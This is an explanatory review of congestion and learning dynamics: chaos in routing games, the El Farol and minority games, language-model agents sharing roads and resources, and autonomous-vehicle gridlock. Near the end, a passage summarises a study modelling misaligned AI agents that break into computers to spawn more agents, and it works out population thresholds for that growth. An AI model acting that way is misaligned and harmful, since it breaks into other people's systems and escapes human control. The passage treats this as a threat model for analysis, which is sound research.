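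The supplement to *The route to chaos in routing games* extends the results to any number of parallel roads. With three or more, chaos occurs even if all the roads are identical. The supplement also covers finite numbers of drivers, although the proof assumes that they all start with the same probabilities.

The swings add more delay when delay rises more steeply with load. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) consider two identical roads whose delay grows with the *p*th power of the load in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*. As demand rises, the average delay approaches 2^*p* times the optimum. For the fourth-power delays that traffic engineers use, this limit is 16 times the optimum, whereas the worst possible price of anarchy is 2.15. The strength of the drivers' reaction also grows with the *p*th power of the population, so with fourth-power delays, doubling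 the number of drivers makes the reaction 16 times as strong.

### What the threshold depends on

The most contested assumption is that drivers react to delays measured in minutes. If they divided every delay by the longest possible one, which grows in proportion to *N*, then *a* would not increase with the population and the threshold would disappear. Standard proofs that learning works well in congestion games rescale delays this way and use a small or shrinking learning rate.

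Chotibut and colleagues reply in the supplement that a driver delayed by 20 minutes in New York can't divide that delay by the longest possible one, because she doesn't know how long the delay would be if every driver in the city took the same street. Compared with that maximum, 20 minutes is almost nothing, so she would hardly react. She would react even less to the same delay if she moved to a larger city.

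A referee was unsure about this in a review that NeurIPS (2020) published with *The route to chaos in routing games*. Agents who repeatedly face a fixed load would probably adapt their learning to it, but agents whose roads gradually become busier might well overreact. The threshold is therefore more plausible for a growing population than for an equally large one whose size has long been stable.

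Chotibut and colleagues cite a study that estimated people's sensitivity to payoffs at 6.8 in one kind of game, or at 18 and 3 when it allowed for two types of player. These values are far larger than the standard proofs allow, but they come from games with other payoffs and can't be compared directly with the limit of 8 for two roads. In the supplement, the researchers do not claim that the rule is always a plausible model of people.

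The same referee asked whether chaos would still occur if drivers had different learning rates. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) proved that fast learning still leads to chaos when the roads differ, even if agents vary in both learning rate and initial beliefs. The population's average behaviour still matches the equilibrium in the long run, although an individual agent's may not.

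Differences between agents can nevertheless raise the threshold. In the model, an equilibrium withstands small disturbances if the average of *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ) over all agents is below 2, where *a*ᵢ is agent *i*'s strength of reaction and *x*ᵢ its probability of taking the first road. For identical drivers who choose evenly, this gives the limit of 8 again. If half of the drivers instead take the first road 90 percent of the time and the other half take the second road 90 percent of the time, *x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ) falls from 0.25 to 0.09. The threshold then rises from 2,000 drivers to about 5,600, because drivers with firm habits barely react to yesterday's delay.

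Staggered decisions have a similar effect. The proofs assume that everyone updates after every round. If only a random tenth of the drivers reconsidered each day, and reacted only to the previous day's times, the correction would be a tenth as large and the threshold ten times as high. If agents move one at a time and each move is an improvement, Rosenthal's potential guarantees that they reach an equilibrium.

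Bielawski and colleagues' 2022 model lets drivers discount past experience. For *b* = 0.4, discarding half of it each day replaces chaos with at most a two-day cycle. But forgetting also lowers the threshold at which swings begin, because accumulated experience dampens drivers' response to a single bad trip. For an even split, the threshold falls from 8 to 6, and to 4 if drivers remember only the previous day.

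At a given load, a slow enough learning rate always restores convergence. The best rate is half the critical one, and at that rate small deviations disappear almost completely in one step. Piliouras and colleagues point out that selfish agents would need to know the total population and the steepness of the delays to find this rate. Even at the best rate, if delays grow with the fourth power of traffic, a traffic increase of just 19 percent doubles the reaction and reaches the threshold.

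The supplement shows that a population can stay chaotic forever even if its agents' learning rate keeps shrinking. This can happen when the rate falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of days and the population grows in proportion to that square root, doubling whenever the number of days quadruples.

### The El Farol bar and the minority game

*Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) shows that multiplicative weights also produces chaos when only one of two roads gets congested and the other takes a fixed time. Staying at home is another alternative that doesn't get crowded.

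The economist Brian Arthur made that choice famous in 1994 with the El Farol problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe. In the usual version, 100 people decide each week whether to go, and the bar is enjoyable only if no more than 60 do. They can't communicate and must predict attendance from past weeks, as *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) explains. Arthur gave each simulated agent several forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week", and the agent followed whichever had recently been most accurate.

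When everyone shares a forecast, their response makes it wrong. If all 100 people expect 40 guests, they all go, and if they all expect 80, nobody does. Arthur's agents avoided these extremes because they used different rules from one another. Attendance never settled, but its average stayed close to 60. Bielawski and colleagues present their 2025 theorem as a mathematical counterpart to this finding, since their learners' average behaviour also matches the equilibrium while the daily numbers keep changing.

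*AI-Farol* (2026) cites a proof that even the game's stable outcomes, its equilibria, are either unfair or inefficient. If the same 60 people go every week, the bar is always full and pleasant, but the other 40 never enjoy it. If everyone goes with a probability of about 60 percent, all have the same chance, but the bar is too crowded on nearly half the nights. Going is then no better on average than staying at home if a bad night is as unpleasant as a good night is enjoyable. In a restructured version of the game, from the same source as the proof, several kinds of learner reach fair and efficient outcomes.

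Simple learners tend towards an unfair division in which some always go and others always stay away. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, which puts AI agents in a similar game, cites earlier work predicting this division among reinforcement learners. The division is hard to disturb because agents with fixed habits react little to one crowded night. *AI-Farol* describes an older simulation in which attendance became stable because a "vacillating agent" gave up some of its own payoff by switching back and forth.

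In 1997 the physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang reduced the problem to the minority game. An odd number of agents repeatedly choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Each agent remembers the winning side in the last *m* rounds. It also has a few fixed strategies, each of which assigns a side to every possible history of that length. In each round, it plays the strategy that would have won most often so far.

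Random choice is a natural benchmark. If 101 agents each toss a coin to pick a side, the number on one side typically differs from the average of 50.5 by about 5. Larger differences mean fewer winners. In 1999 Robert Savit, Radu Manuca and Rick Riolo found that adaptive agents can do better or worse than random choice, depending on the ratio of the number of possible histories, 2^*m*, to the number of agents.

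With a memory of *m* = 2, there are four histories and only 16 possible strategies. If each of 101 agents holds two strategies, many agents must share the same one, so they move together and the swings are larger than if each agent tossed a coin. Coordination is best when the number of histories is about a third of the number of agents, for example 32 histories (*m* = 5) for about 95 agents. The agents' strategies then differ enough to offset one another, and the swings are smaller than with coin tosses. With a much longer memory, the agents behave almost as if they chose at random.

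For a given memory, this is a threshold in population size. As more agents join, they first coordinate better, then worse, and eventually do worse than if they had all chosen at random. Unlike the threshold for two roads, this one can be crossed without longer delays or stronger reactions, because a large population runs out of different ways to respond.

Other kinds of learner can avoid the crowding. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that agents using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action as it goes, can reach optimal coordination in the minority game. But learning generally gets harder with more players. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) found that for games with randomly drawn payoffs and many possible actions, the range of conditions under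 which learning settles shrinks to zero as the number of players grows. This result doesn't apply directly to congestion games, which are far more structured than random ones.

### Who bears the cost of learning

When traffic swings between two identical roads, quick learners lose the most time. Suppose half of the 2,500 drivers reduce a road's weight by about 10 percent per minute of delay and the other half by about 26 percent. If both groups start close to an even split, Bielawski and colleagues' 2025 model leads to a two-day cycle. The quick learners average 17.9 minutes and the slow ones 14.8, while everyone would take 12.5 at equilibrium. The quick learners react more strongly to yesterday's delay, so more of them end up on today's crowded road.

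The opposite happened in simulations of networks with new routes. In *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) simulated 200 Q-learning commuters on a version of Braess's network, with 100 starting from each of two points. Neither group had a lasting advantage when both learned at the same rate, but when one learned up to five times as fast as the other, its trips became shorter and stayed shorter after a new link opened. The total cost was about the same in both cases, so an efficiency measure alone would not have shown the difference.

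They also simulated a simplified Amsterdam metro, where the price of anarchy is 1 with or without two extensions to the network. At equilibrium, both extensions reduce total travel cost and narrow the gap between commuters from the west and the east. But with learning, the first extension, the North–South line, left western commuters with longer trips than at equilibrium if eastern commuters learned faster. After the second, a hypothetical line from the west to Amstel station, commuters with some combinations of learning rates never reached equilibrium.

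The contrast with the two roads probably comes from how long the agents keep reacting. Michailidis and colleagues' commuters experiment less over time, so their choices can settle, and those who learn first can take the best new routes. When agents use multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate, heavy traffic keeps the population swinging between routes, and reacting fast remains a disadvantage.

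Vyas, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Games with Rational and Herding Players*, compare players who choose the best option for themselves with players who follow the majority. The first group always benefits from the presence of the second, and in some games the followers do well too. The paper analyzes equilibria and leaves open whether learners would reach them.

Michailidis and colleagues use a fast learning rate to represent wealth, citing evidence that richer people explore more and tolerate more risk. But the evidence is about exploration, which their simulations kept the same for both groups, so the link between learning rate and income is a conjecture. Slow convergence could still matter in practice. With very unequal learning rates, the metro simulations stayed inefficient for thousands of rounds, even on the networks where they eventually reached the equilibrium. A thousand rounds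 is about four years at one commute per working day.

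## Experiments with language-model agents that share a limited resource

A language-model agent reads a description of its situation and writes back a choice, whereas the drivers in the learning models react to travel times by a fixed formula. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on its model and on the wording of the description. When many agents run on the same model and read the same text, their choices tend to be correlated.

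*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* gives a formula for the effect on demand. Suppose *N* agents each request one unit of a resource with probability *p*, and any two agents' choices have correlation *r*, which is 0 if they choose independently and 1 if they always choose alike. Average demand is *Np* in both cases. The variance of demand, a measure of how far it strays from the average, is

*Np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

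With 100 agents, *p* = 0.5 and a capacity of 60, independent agents overload the resource in about 2 percent of rounds. A correlation of 0.1 between agents' choices raises this to about 26 percent, although average demand is still 50. This weak correlation has a large effect because it adds to the variance of demand once for every pair of agents, and 100 agents form 4,950 pairs.

The same calculation, which approximates demand by a normal distribution, gives these overload rates when capacity grows in step with the population:

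| Agents | Capacity | Independent choices | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 17% | 25% |
| 100 | 60 | 2% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 600 | almost 0% | 26% |

A moderate reserve of capacity is enough for a large population of agents that choose independently, because their choices largely cancel out. But a reserve that protects 1,000 independent agents is too small for 1,000 similar agents in a quarter of rounds, because their choices are correlated.

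Agents' requests can be correlated even when the agents don't copy one another. Suppose each of the 100 agents decides at random whether to make a request, but news they all read sets the probability at 66 percent in half of the rounds and 34 percent in the rest. The correlation between any two agents' requests is then about 0.1. The overload rate is 44 percent, well above the approximation, because demand clusters around 34 and 66 instead of 50. High average demand can also cause overload without any correlation, so an experiment has to measure both average demand and correlation.

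### A warning that crowds one road

In August and September 2026, Ezaki and colleagues tested the effect of shared news with a game on two identical roads. If *n* of *N* agents take a road, the trip on it takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes. An even split gives everyone 60 minutes and is both the equilibrium and the optimum. The price of anarchy is therefore 1, and any average time above 60 minutes comes from an uneven split. If a share *x* takes one of the roads, the average trip takes 60 + 160(*x* − ½)² minutes.

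Each run had 50 agents and lasted 60 simulated days. Every decision was a separate request to GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, with extended reasoning turned off. The prompt contained the rules, a sentence about the agent's tolerance for slow trips, the roads it had taken and its travel times over the last five days, and a traffic broadcast. It also included an instruction to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. Agents could not communicate or see each other's choices.

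The researchers compared four broadcasts in ten runs each:

| Broadcast | Agents on the busier road | Agents changing road each day | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 99% | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times | 73% | 66% | 71 |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 63% | 71% | 64 |
| The tip and a warning that many drivers may follow it | 96% | 7% | 95 |

Coin tosses would have given 60.8 minutes, so the agents did worse than chance under every broadcast.

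Without a broadcast, the agents swung between the roads much like fast learners in heavy traffic. In one run, 29 of the 50 agents were on the slower road on the second day. All 29 switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, so the next day's split was 48 to 2. From then on, nearly all the agents changed roads every morning.

The warning produced a standing jam instead. The tip named the almost empty road, and the agents, apparently expecting a rush to it, stayed on the crowded one. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone, so this was not an equilibrium. In one run, agents mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road in 89 percent of their stated reasons, though such explanations don't show how a model reached its choice. Experience did little to break the jam. In groups of 20, agents switched after only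 3 percent of slow days, and the few that had a fast day nearly always went back to the crowded road. The researchers extended all ten runs to day 100, and the jam persisted in every one.

The jam cleared after Ezaki and colleagues replaced the warning with the previous day's travel times on day 31. Almost everyone switched to the empty road that day, and the average trip still took 94 to 100 minutes. The swings between roads then shrank, and trips on days 36 to 50 averaged 67 to 74 minutes, about the same as in groups that had seen travel times from the start. Replacing travel times with the warning caused a jam immediately. The earlier state had no lasting effect, so this is not a tipping point in the strict sense.

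Groups of 20 agents had nearly the same travel times as groups of 50, so this isn't a threshold in population size either. The game could hardly have shown one, because travel time depends on the share of agents on a road, not their number. Rescaling delays in this way also removes the threshold for drivers who learn by multiplicative weights.

Reporting yesterday's travel times slowed simulated learners but sped up language-model agents. Ezaki and colleagues gave the same game to simulated learners that estimate each road's travel time from experience and usually pick the faster one. These learners needed 61 minutes without the report and 91 with it, because the shared report synchronised them. For the language-model agents, the same report cut the average from 96 minutes to 71. A planner who tested only conventional learners would therefore have withheld a report that helped the language-model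 agents.

### Who reads the message, and which model reads it

Average trips were shortest when only some of the agents were warned. In groups of 20 where the unwarned agents read the previous day's travel times, the average trip took 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with 5 warned, 69 with 10, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20. In groups of 50, the shortest average was about 64 minutes, with 12 agents warned.

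Two biased groups can share the roads better together than either would alone, mostly because their biases offset each other. About 70 percent of agents that read travel times chose the road that had been emptier, compared with 4 percent of agents that read the warning. If 30 percent of the population reads the warning, about half of all agents choose each road. This calculation predicts an average travel time close to 60 minutes at the best mixture, so it misses some of the day-to-day variation.

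*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* reports a similar pattern across several tasks. Additions that were the same for all agents kept their choices aligned, and the additions that helped were those that differed from agent to agent. In a task with a target rate of participation, agents that shared an identifier became unanimous, while private random numbers brought the group's losses close to those of independent choice. An accurate, shared report of one success led agents to use a service that had recovered, but they then competed for its capacity at the same time.

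In the road game, the effect of extra information depended on whether it was added to the tip or the warning. When Ezaki and colleagues added the previous day's travel times to the tip, the average trip lengthened from 64 minutes to 80, and all five populations began to oscillate. Adding the same times to the warning shortened the average trip from 95 minutes to 86. Wording also affected the results. A more emphatic warning put nearly everyone on one road, one paraphrase had the same effect as the original, and another produced an average trip of 83 minutes.

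The effect also depended on the model. These are averages over five runs of 50 agents:

| Model and setting | Tip (minutes) | Tip and warning (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65.2 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 66.9 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62.3 | 74.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 67.8 | 78.4 |
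| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning (its default) | 92.4 | 89.5 |

The warning added only 3 to 5 minutes for Claude and Gemini, largely because only about a quarter of these agents took the recommended road even when they read the tip alone. For GPT-5.4 mini, reasoning removed most of the damage. For the newer GPT-6 Luna, reasoning led agents to jam one road in every run, even when they read only the tip. Luna's agents seem to have come up with the warning by themselves, since in one run with the tip alone, 88 percent of their stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, compared with 61 percent for GPT-5.4 mini.

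Thinking about what others will do, normally a good strategy, fails here because every agent reaches the same conclusion and none accounts for this. Populations that mix different models might do better, but Ezaki and colleagues did not test any.

### People on the same roads

Twelve groups of 20 people also played the game for 40 rounds, with a bonus for short trips. Their average trip took 62.0 minutes when they read the previous day's travel times and 61.8 when they read the tip and the warning. Twenty players choosing by coin toss would average 62.0 minutes. Groups of 20 GPT agents averaged 73 and 96 minutes in the same two conditions.

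On average, people followed the tip in 51 percent of rounds, but they did not choose at random. Some followed it most of the time and others avoided it most of the time, and these habits were fairly stable between the two halves of the game. Among 100 agents that read the warning, 98 followed the tip less than a tenth of the time. The opposite habits in the human groups thus offset each other, which is the kind of variety that steadies a population of learners. The instructions may explain part of the difference, since only the agents were asked to think about how others would react. The two experiments also took place at different times and with different incentives.

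Another 240 people then shared roads with GPT agents, and everyone read the tip and the warning. The people knew that some players were AI-controlled but not how many.

| Agents in a group of 20 | Average trip | People's trips | Agents' trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 62 | – |
| 5 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 62 | 57 | 67 |
| 15 | 71 | 44 | 80 |
| 20 | 96 | – | 96 |

The people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, doing so in 65 percent of rounds with 5 agents and 91 percent with 15. They probably learned this from their own travel times, because they had little idea how many of the players were AI. Their average guess was 63 to 69 percent, whether the true figure was 25 or 75 percent.

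With 15 agents on one road, the average can't fall below 70 minutes even if all five people take the other road. The observed 71 was therefore almost the best that people could achieve. With up to 10 agents, people could in principle restore an even split. The experiment therefore has a threshold at half the population. If agents that choose alike make up more than half, nobody else's choices can balance the roads.

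The group average hides the difference between the agents' and the people's travel times. With 10 agents, the average was only 2 minutes above the optimum, but the agents' trips took 9 minutes longer than the people's. With 15 agents, they took 37 minutes longer. If clients bore their agents' delays, anyone who delegated the choice would have been worse off for it. The agents in these groups used the same model and setting as the agents that had jammed one road in every earlier run, so the gap could be much smaller with other models.

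Imbalance rose with the number of agents in all eight sets of groups compared. The formal test treats these sets as independent, but some were recruited in the same sessions. If sets recruited together count as one, too few remain for a statistically significant result.

### How an agent reads its own history

A language model has no memory between requests, so experimenters must decide how to describe the earlier rounds to it. *Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing Games* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) tested eight descriptions with 18 GPT-4o agents over 40 rounds, following an earlier laboratory experiment with 18 people. Each description gave an agent either a transcript of all previous exchanges or a short summary, showed either everyone's choices or only the agent's own, and reported either the agent's payoff or its regret, which is how much more it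 would have earned on the best route.

On a network with two equivalent routes, nine agents should take each. The less crowded route carried about 40 percent of the agents on average when they were given summaries, but only about 15 percent when they were given full transcripts. Goodyear and colleagues suspect that agents with a transcript reacted mainly to the latest round. This would fit the learning models, in which traffic becomes unstable at lower loads when drivers remember only the previous day. Agents also switched less often when they saw only their own choices.

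The second network added a cross-link, as in Braess's paradox. At equilibrium, all 18 agents use the link and each loses 360 points, compared with 300 without it. An average of only 4.7 agents used the link when they received transcripts of everyone's choices and payoffs, compared with 17.7 when each received a summary of its own choices and regrets. The average was 14.8 for the people in the earlier experiment and 13.9 for simulated drivers using multiplicative weights.

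Goodyear and colleagues measure how close agents come to equilibrium, but on this network the equilibrium has high costs. The descriptions that helped agents find their own best route raised their costs here and lowered them on the two equivalent routes. Better individual decisions help the group only if the equilibrium is good for the group.

This network has a threshold in population size. With *N* agents, a trip costs 5*N* + 210 points without the link and 20*N* points when everyone uses it, so the link raises the cost once *N* exceeds 14. The harm ends at 42 agents, when all of them have returned to the old routes. These figures follow from the cost formulas. The experiment kept the population at 18, so it can't show whether language-model agents would follow the predicted curve.

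### Agents that request too much

In an access game, unlike a choice of road, attempts fail when too many agents request access. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 agents around a simulated bar with a limit of 60 percent. The agents developed an unprompted wish to go and did not fully solve the problem. According to Mori and Johnson's *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, attendance in this experiment fluctuated slightly above the limit.

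Mori and Johnson ran 43 games, each with three or four agents and a capacity of one or two units. They told the agents the group size and the capacity, and showed them the demand in recent rounds. An agent scored a point if it requested a unit and demand stayed within capacity, or if it did not request one and demand exceeded capacity. Otherwise it lost a point.

With four agents and two units, groups of older or smaller models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku overloaded the resource in 53.8 percent of rounds. Groups of larger models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so in 72.5 percent. Agents that request at random with probability *C*/*N*, here one half, would overload it in 31 percent.

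But the random agents are set to match average demand to capacity, whereas Mori and Johnson asked the language-model agents to maximise their own points. If all four agents request with the same probability, that probability is 65 percent at equilibrium. At that rate, a request is as likely to succeed as holding back is to be rewarded, and the resource is overloaded in 57 percent of rounds. The smaller models thus overloaded the resource about as often as rational, self-interested agents would have, and only the larger models did so clearly more often.

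The evidence that larger models do worse is weak. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in the personalities they assigned to agents and in how they added randomness, and they give no margin of error. The 72.5 percent overload rate is also hard to reconcile with another of their results. When four agents share two units, an overload involves at least three of them, so the average agent must have taken part in overloads in at least 54 percent of rounds. Yet they place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent, large-model runs in a cluster whose members took part in overloads in only 21 percent of rounds on average. Both figures can be right only if they come from different runs.

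Instructions made a larger difference than model size. In games with three agents and one unit, Mori and Johnson gave all the agents in a group the same personality:

| Personality | Overload rate |
|---|---|
| Cautious | 25% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
| Expects recent patterns to continue | 81% |
| Optimistic | 89% |
| Random choice at *C*/*N* | 26% |

The researchers attribute overload to the agents' similar reasoning, which they say makes the agents' choices correlated. Their measurements give little support for this here, because choices were almost uncorrelated in all four groups. Frequent requests are enough to explain the result. With a capacity of one unit, three agents that each independently request a unit 80 percent of the time cause overload in about 90 percent of rounds.

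Besides overloading the resource, many agents went long periods without a unit. Across all the games, about half of the agents requested a unit in 85 percent of rounds and seldom got one. Another quarter requested one in only 20 percent of rounds, and their longest spell without a unit averaged 73.5 rounds. An overload alarm would not detect a device that has stopped requesting units. No group of agents settled near the steady *C*/*N* rate, even after 100 rounds of feedback.

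### Capacity per agent as a predictor

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson proposes that the ratio *C*/*N* determines whether more sophisticated agents help or harm. His main experiment tests seven agents at capacities from one to six. The agents run on GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, old models with 124 to 410 million parameters, which Johnson considers typical of what a small device could run offline.

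These models don't read a description of the game. Each receives a string of digits, the number of requests in recent rounds, and predicts the next digit. Outside code adds up the probabilities of all digits up to *C*, which gives the forecast chance *q* that the resource will have room. Each agent also has a disposition *d* between 0 and 1, and it requests a unit with probability

*dq* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *q*).

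An agent with *d* = 1 follows the forecast, and one with *d* = 0 does the opposite.

Johnson compared five kinds of population. In the simplest, each agent independently requested the resource with probability *C*/*N*. The other four were made up of identical models that learned, diverse models that didn't, diverse models that learned, or diverse models that learned and formed groups. When *C*/*N* was below about 0.5, the simplest population had the fewest overloads and the identical learners had the most. Above 0.5, the diverse learners had almost none, with or without groups. The crossover was again near 0.5 with 11 and 15 agents.

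Grouping lowered the overload rate when the resource was scarce. With 15 agents, the rate fell by 12 percentage points at *C*/*N* = 0.4 but rose by 9 points at 0.67. Johnson explains this by the size of the blocs. Seven agents typically split into two opposing groups of three and a loner, so no more than three moved together. The sum of the squared bloc sizes, which governs the swings in demand, was then 19, compared with 49 if all seven had moved together. However, a separate program, not the language models, assigned agents to the groups using a rule about loyalty and defection.

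Much of the crossover also follows from the setup. The seven dispositions are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 at the start. If the models make the same forecast, average demand is therefore exactly 3.5, whatever the forecast and whatever the capacity. Johnson reports that in the populations with groups it stayed around 3 to 4. Seven agents that simply toss fair coins have the same average demand, and their overload rate crosses that of the *C*/*N* agents at the same place:

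| Capacity | *C*/*N* | Requests with probability *C*/*N* | Requests with probability ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.57 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 0.86 | 34% | 1% |

At a capacity of one, the coin-tossers' overload rate of 94 percent is close to the 91.5 percent that Johnson measured for the most sophisticated population. Overload rates are low at high capacity, but at a capacity of six, an average demand of 3.5 leaves two or three units idle.

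The comparison with the simplest population is also uneven, because its agents request at a rate of exactly *C*/*N*, while the others never learn *C* or *N*. Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to install identical cheap software. That software would need the numbers of cars and stations, which the learning agents lacked.

*C*/*N* is still useful, but only together with the rate at which agents make requests. Overload becomes common when the average request rate *p* exceeds *C*/*N*. Four charging stations would reach that point at eight cars if each car requests half the time (*C*/*N* = 0.5), and at five cars if each requests 80 percent of the time. This threshold in population size is the ordinary capacity threshold, and overload ends when enough cars leave.

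That threshold is less sharp when agents' choices are correlated. For 100 independent agents with *p* = 0.5, raising capacity from 40 to 60 cuts the overload rate from 97 percent to 2 percent. With a correlation of 0.1, the same increase cuts it only from 72 percent to 26 percent. An operator of similar agents would therefore see overloads well before average demand reached capacity, and would still see them after adding substantial capacity.

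### Congestion as an upper limit on a population

In these experiments the researchers fix the number of agents. Crawley and Tanaka, in *Ecology of AI Agents*, let it change. They model misaligned AI agents that break into computers to start more agents. The agents work together on each attempt, which succeeds with probability *p*(*N*). A success adds *κ* new agents per existing agent, and in the same time a fraction *μ* of the population shuts down or loses access. If an attempt takes time *τ*, the population changes according to

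*τ* d*N*/d*t* = *N*(*κp*(*N*) − *μ*).

The population grows when *p*(*N*), the success rate of *N* agents, exceeds *μ*/*κ*. In the main illustration, 16 agents succeed 10 percent of the time, but growth requires 20 percent. Each doubling of the group's useful work lowers the failure rate by about 2.4 percent of its current value, so reaching a 20 percent success rate takes 29 times the useful work of 16 agents.

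How many agents can supply that much work depends on how they get in each other's way:

| Effect of adding agents | Population grows |
|---|---|
| Useful work rises in proportion | above 463 agents |
| Useful work levels off | above about 550 |
| Useful work peaks at 1,500 agents, then falls | between about 761 and 2,610 |

Only the last case has an upper limit. Crawley and Tanaka note that if surplus agents can sit idle or form separate teams, useful work levels off instead, and the population keeps growing. The model assumes an unlimited supply of computers, so its congestion comes from coordination overhead. Unlike in selfish congestion, all the agents work towards the same goal.

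The range from 761 to 2,610 agents is fragile because the success rate peaks at only 20.5 percent, at 1,500 agents, which is half a percentage point above the minimum for growth. A slightly larger benefit from collaboration would widen the range considerably. Crawley and Tanaka found published results on security tasks only for teams of 1, 4 and 16 agents. These teams are far smaller than the sizes at which congestion would begin to matter in the model, and the tasks did not test whether agents could start new agents.

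## Autonomous vehicles and robots in crowded space

A self-driving car can follow the car ahead more closely than a human driver can, and brake more smoothly. Both should increase how much traffic streets can carry before they jam. But autonomous vehicles may also add traffic, disrupt one another while they learn routes, and wait for their owners on the road instead of in a car park. Researchers have mostly studied these effects separately, so their combined effect on the gridlock threshold must be inferred from separate results.

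### Shorter gaps and smoother braking

In an experiment published in 2018, Raphael Stern and colleagues had more than 20 cars drive around a circular track. Stop-and-go waves formed repeatedly, although the track had no junction or bottleneck to cause them. When the researchers controlled the speed of just one car, the waves died down.

Ordinary driver assistance can instead make slowdowns worse. Gunter and colleagues later tested adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car ahead, in seven 2018 car models. They concluded that a slowdown would grow as it passed back along a line of cars using any of the seven systems. The benefit of automation therefore depends on the software.

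Shorter gaps should also let a lane carry more cars. Suppose cars are 5 metres long, travel at 50 km/h, and each keep a gap of 2 metres plus the distance they cover in 1.8 seconds. The lane then carries about 1,560 cars an hour. If the 1.8 seconds is cut to 0.6, it carries about 3,260. With an even mixture of the two, it carries about 2,110, so switching the first half of the cars to the shorter gap adds about 550 cars an hour, and switching the second half adds about 1,150.

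Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of gridlock risks in mixed traffic flow*, used these two gaps in a simulation of part of Shenzhen with 524 one-way road segments. Their autonomous cars were also connected, meaning that they exchanged data with one another. Traffic built up in steps, stayed heavy and then eased over two hours. The researchers counted a run as gridlocked if traffic at any monitored junction stayed slow, dense and nearly unable to leave for a full 90-second signal cycle. That is a local lock-up, which may or may not spread across the network. They ran each mixture of cars 30 times on the full network and 30 times on a simplified one with only the main roads:

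| Connected cars | Gridlock, full network | Typical start (minutes) | Gridlock, main roads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% of runs | 59 | 57% of runs |
| 20% | 100% | 69 | 37% |
| 40% | 83% | 73 | 17% |
| 60% | 63% | 75 | 13% |
| 80% | 20% | 81 | 7% |
| 100% | 17% | 79 | 7% |

The increase from 93 to 100 percent is a difference of only two runs and could be chance, but the drop between 60 and 80 percent is too large to be chance. On the full network, a city might see little protection until most cars had changed over. Leaving out the side streets made gridlock look much rarer, even though the researchers scaled demand to each network's capacity.

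A small cut in demand reduced gridlock more than replacing every car with a connected one. With no connected cars, 4 percent less demand eliminated gridlock in all 30 runs, and 2 percent more caused it in every run. With only connected cars and the original demand, 5 of the 30 runs still locked up. One likely reason is that shorter gaps between cars help only while the cars are moving. A stopped car takes up about as much of the street whether or not it is connected, and full streets block junctions.

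The simulation also favours connected cars because, as the researchers describe it, such a car applies the same following rule whatever is in front of it, even though a human driver ahead would send it no data. But every car kept to a fixed route, so none could steer around a jam. Liu, Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the settings came from earlier publications, not from measurements of dense mixed traffic.

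### More driving and empty cars

They also kept demand the same for every mixture of cars, but it would probably change. People may travel more when they can work or sleep on the way, and driverless cars can make trips empty.

In 2026, Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly of the University of Texas at Arlington reviewed estimates of how self-driving vehicles affect vehicle miles traveled. Lopez (2026), writing for the university in *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag*, reports that they found an average increase of 5.95 percent. The increase was about 5.3 percent for shared vehicles and 6.9 percent for others. According to Nordqvist (2026), in *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic*, the review pooled 195 estimates from 26 articles, and the average is not a measured effect of today's robotaxis.

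Even 6 percent more driving matters in a district close to its limit. The district in the accumulation model can release at most 200 vehicles a minute. With an inflow of 180 a minute, it can absorb a surge of about 3,160 vehicles, but with 6 percent more driving it can absorb only about 2,150. The effect is the same whether people make more trips or longer ones, because longer trips keep each vehicle in the district longer, which lowers the outflow.

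Autonomous driving would restore the margin if it raised the district's maximum outflow by the same 6 percent. Lane capacity could rise by far more, but the Shenzhen simulation suggests that junctions and side streets limit the gain. The timing of the extra miles matters too. An empty car going home at eleven in the morning adds little to congestion, and Mattingly says the effect depends on whether some travel moves to other times of day.

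Some evidence comes from cars already on the road. *Partially automated vehicles increase VMT* (McCahill, 2022) describes a University of Texas at Austin study that linked adaptive cruise control and lane guidance to more driving, after trying to control for people's existing tendencies.

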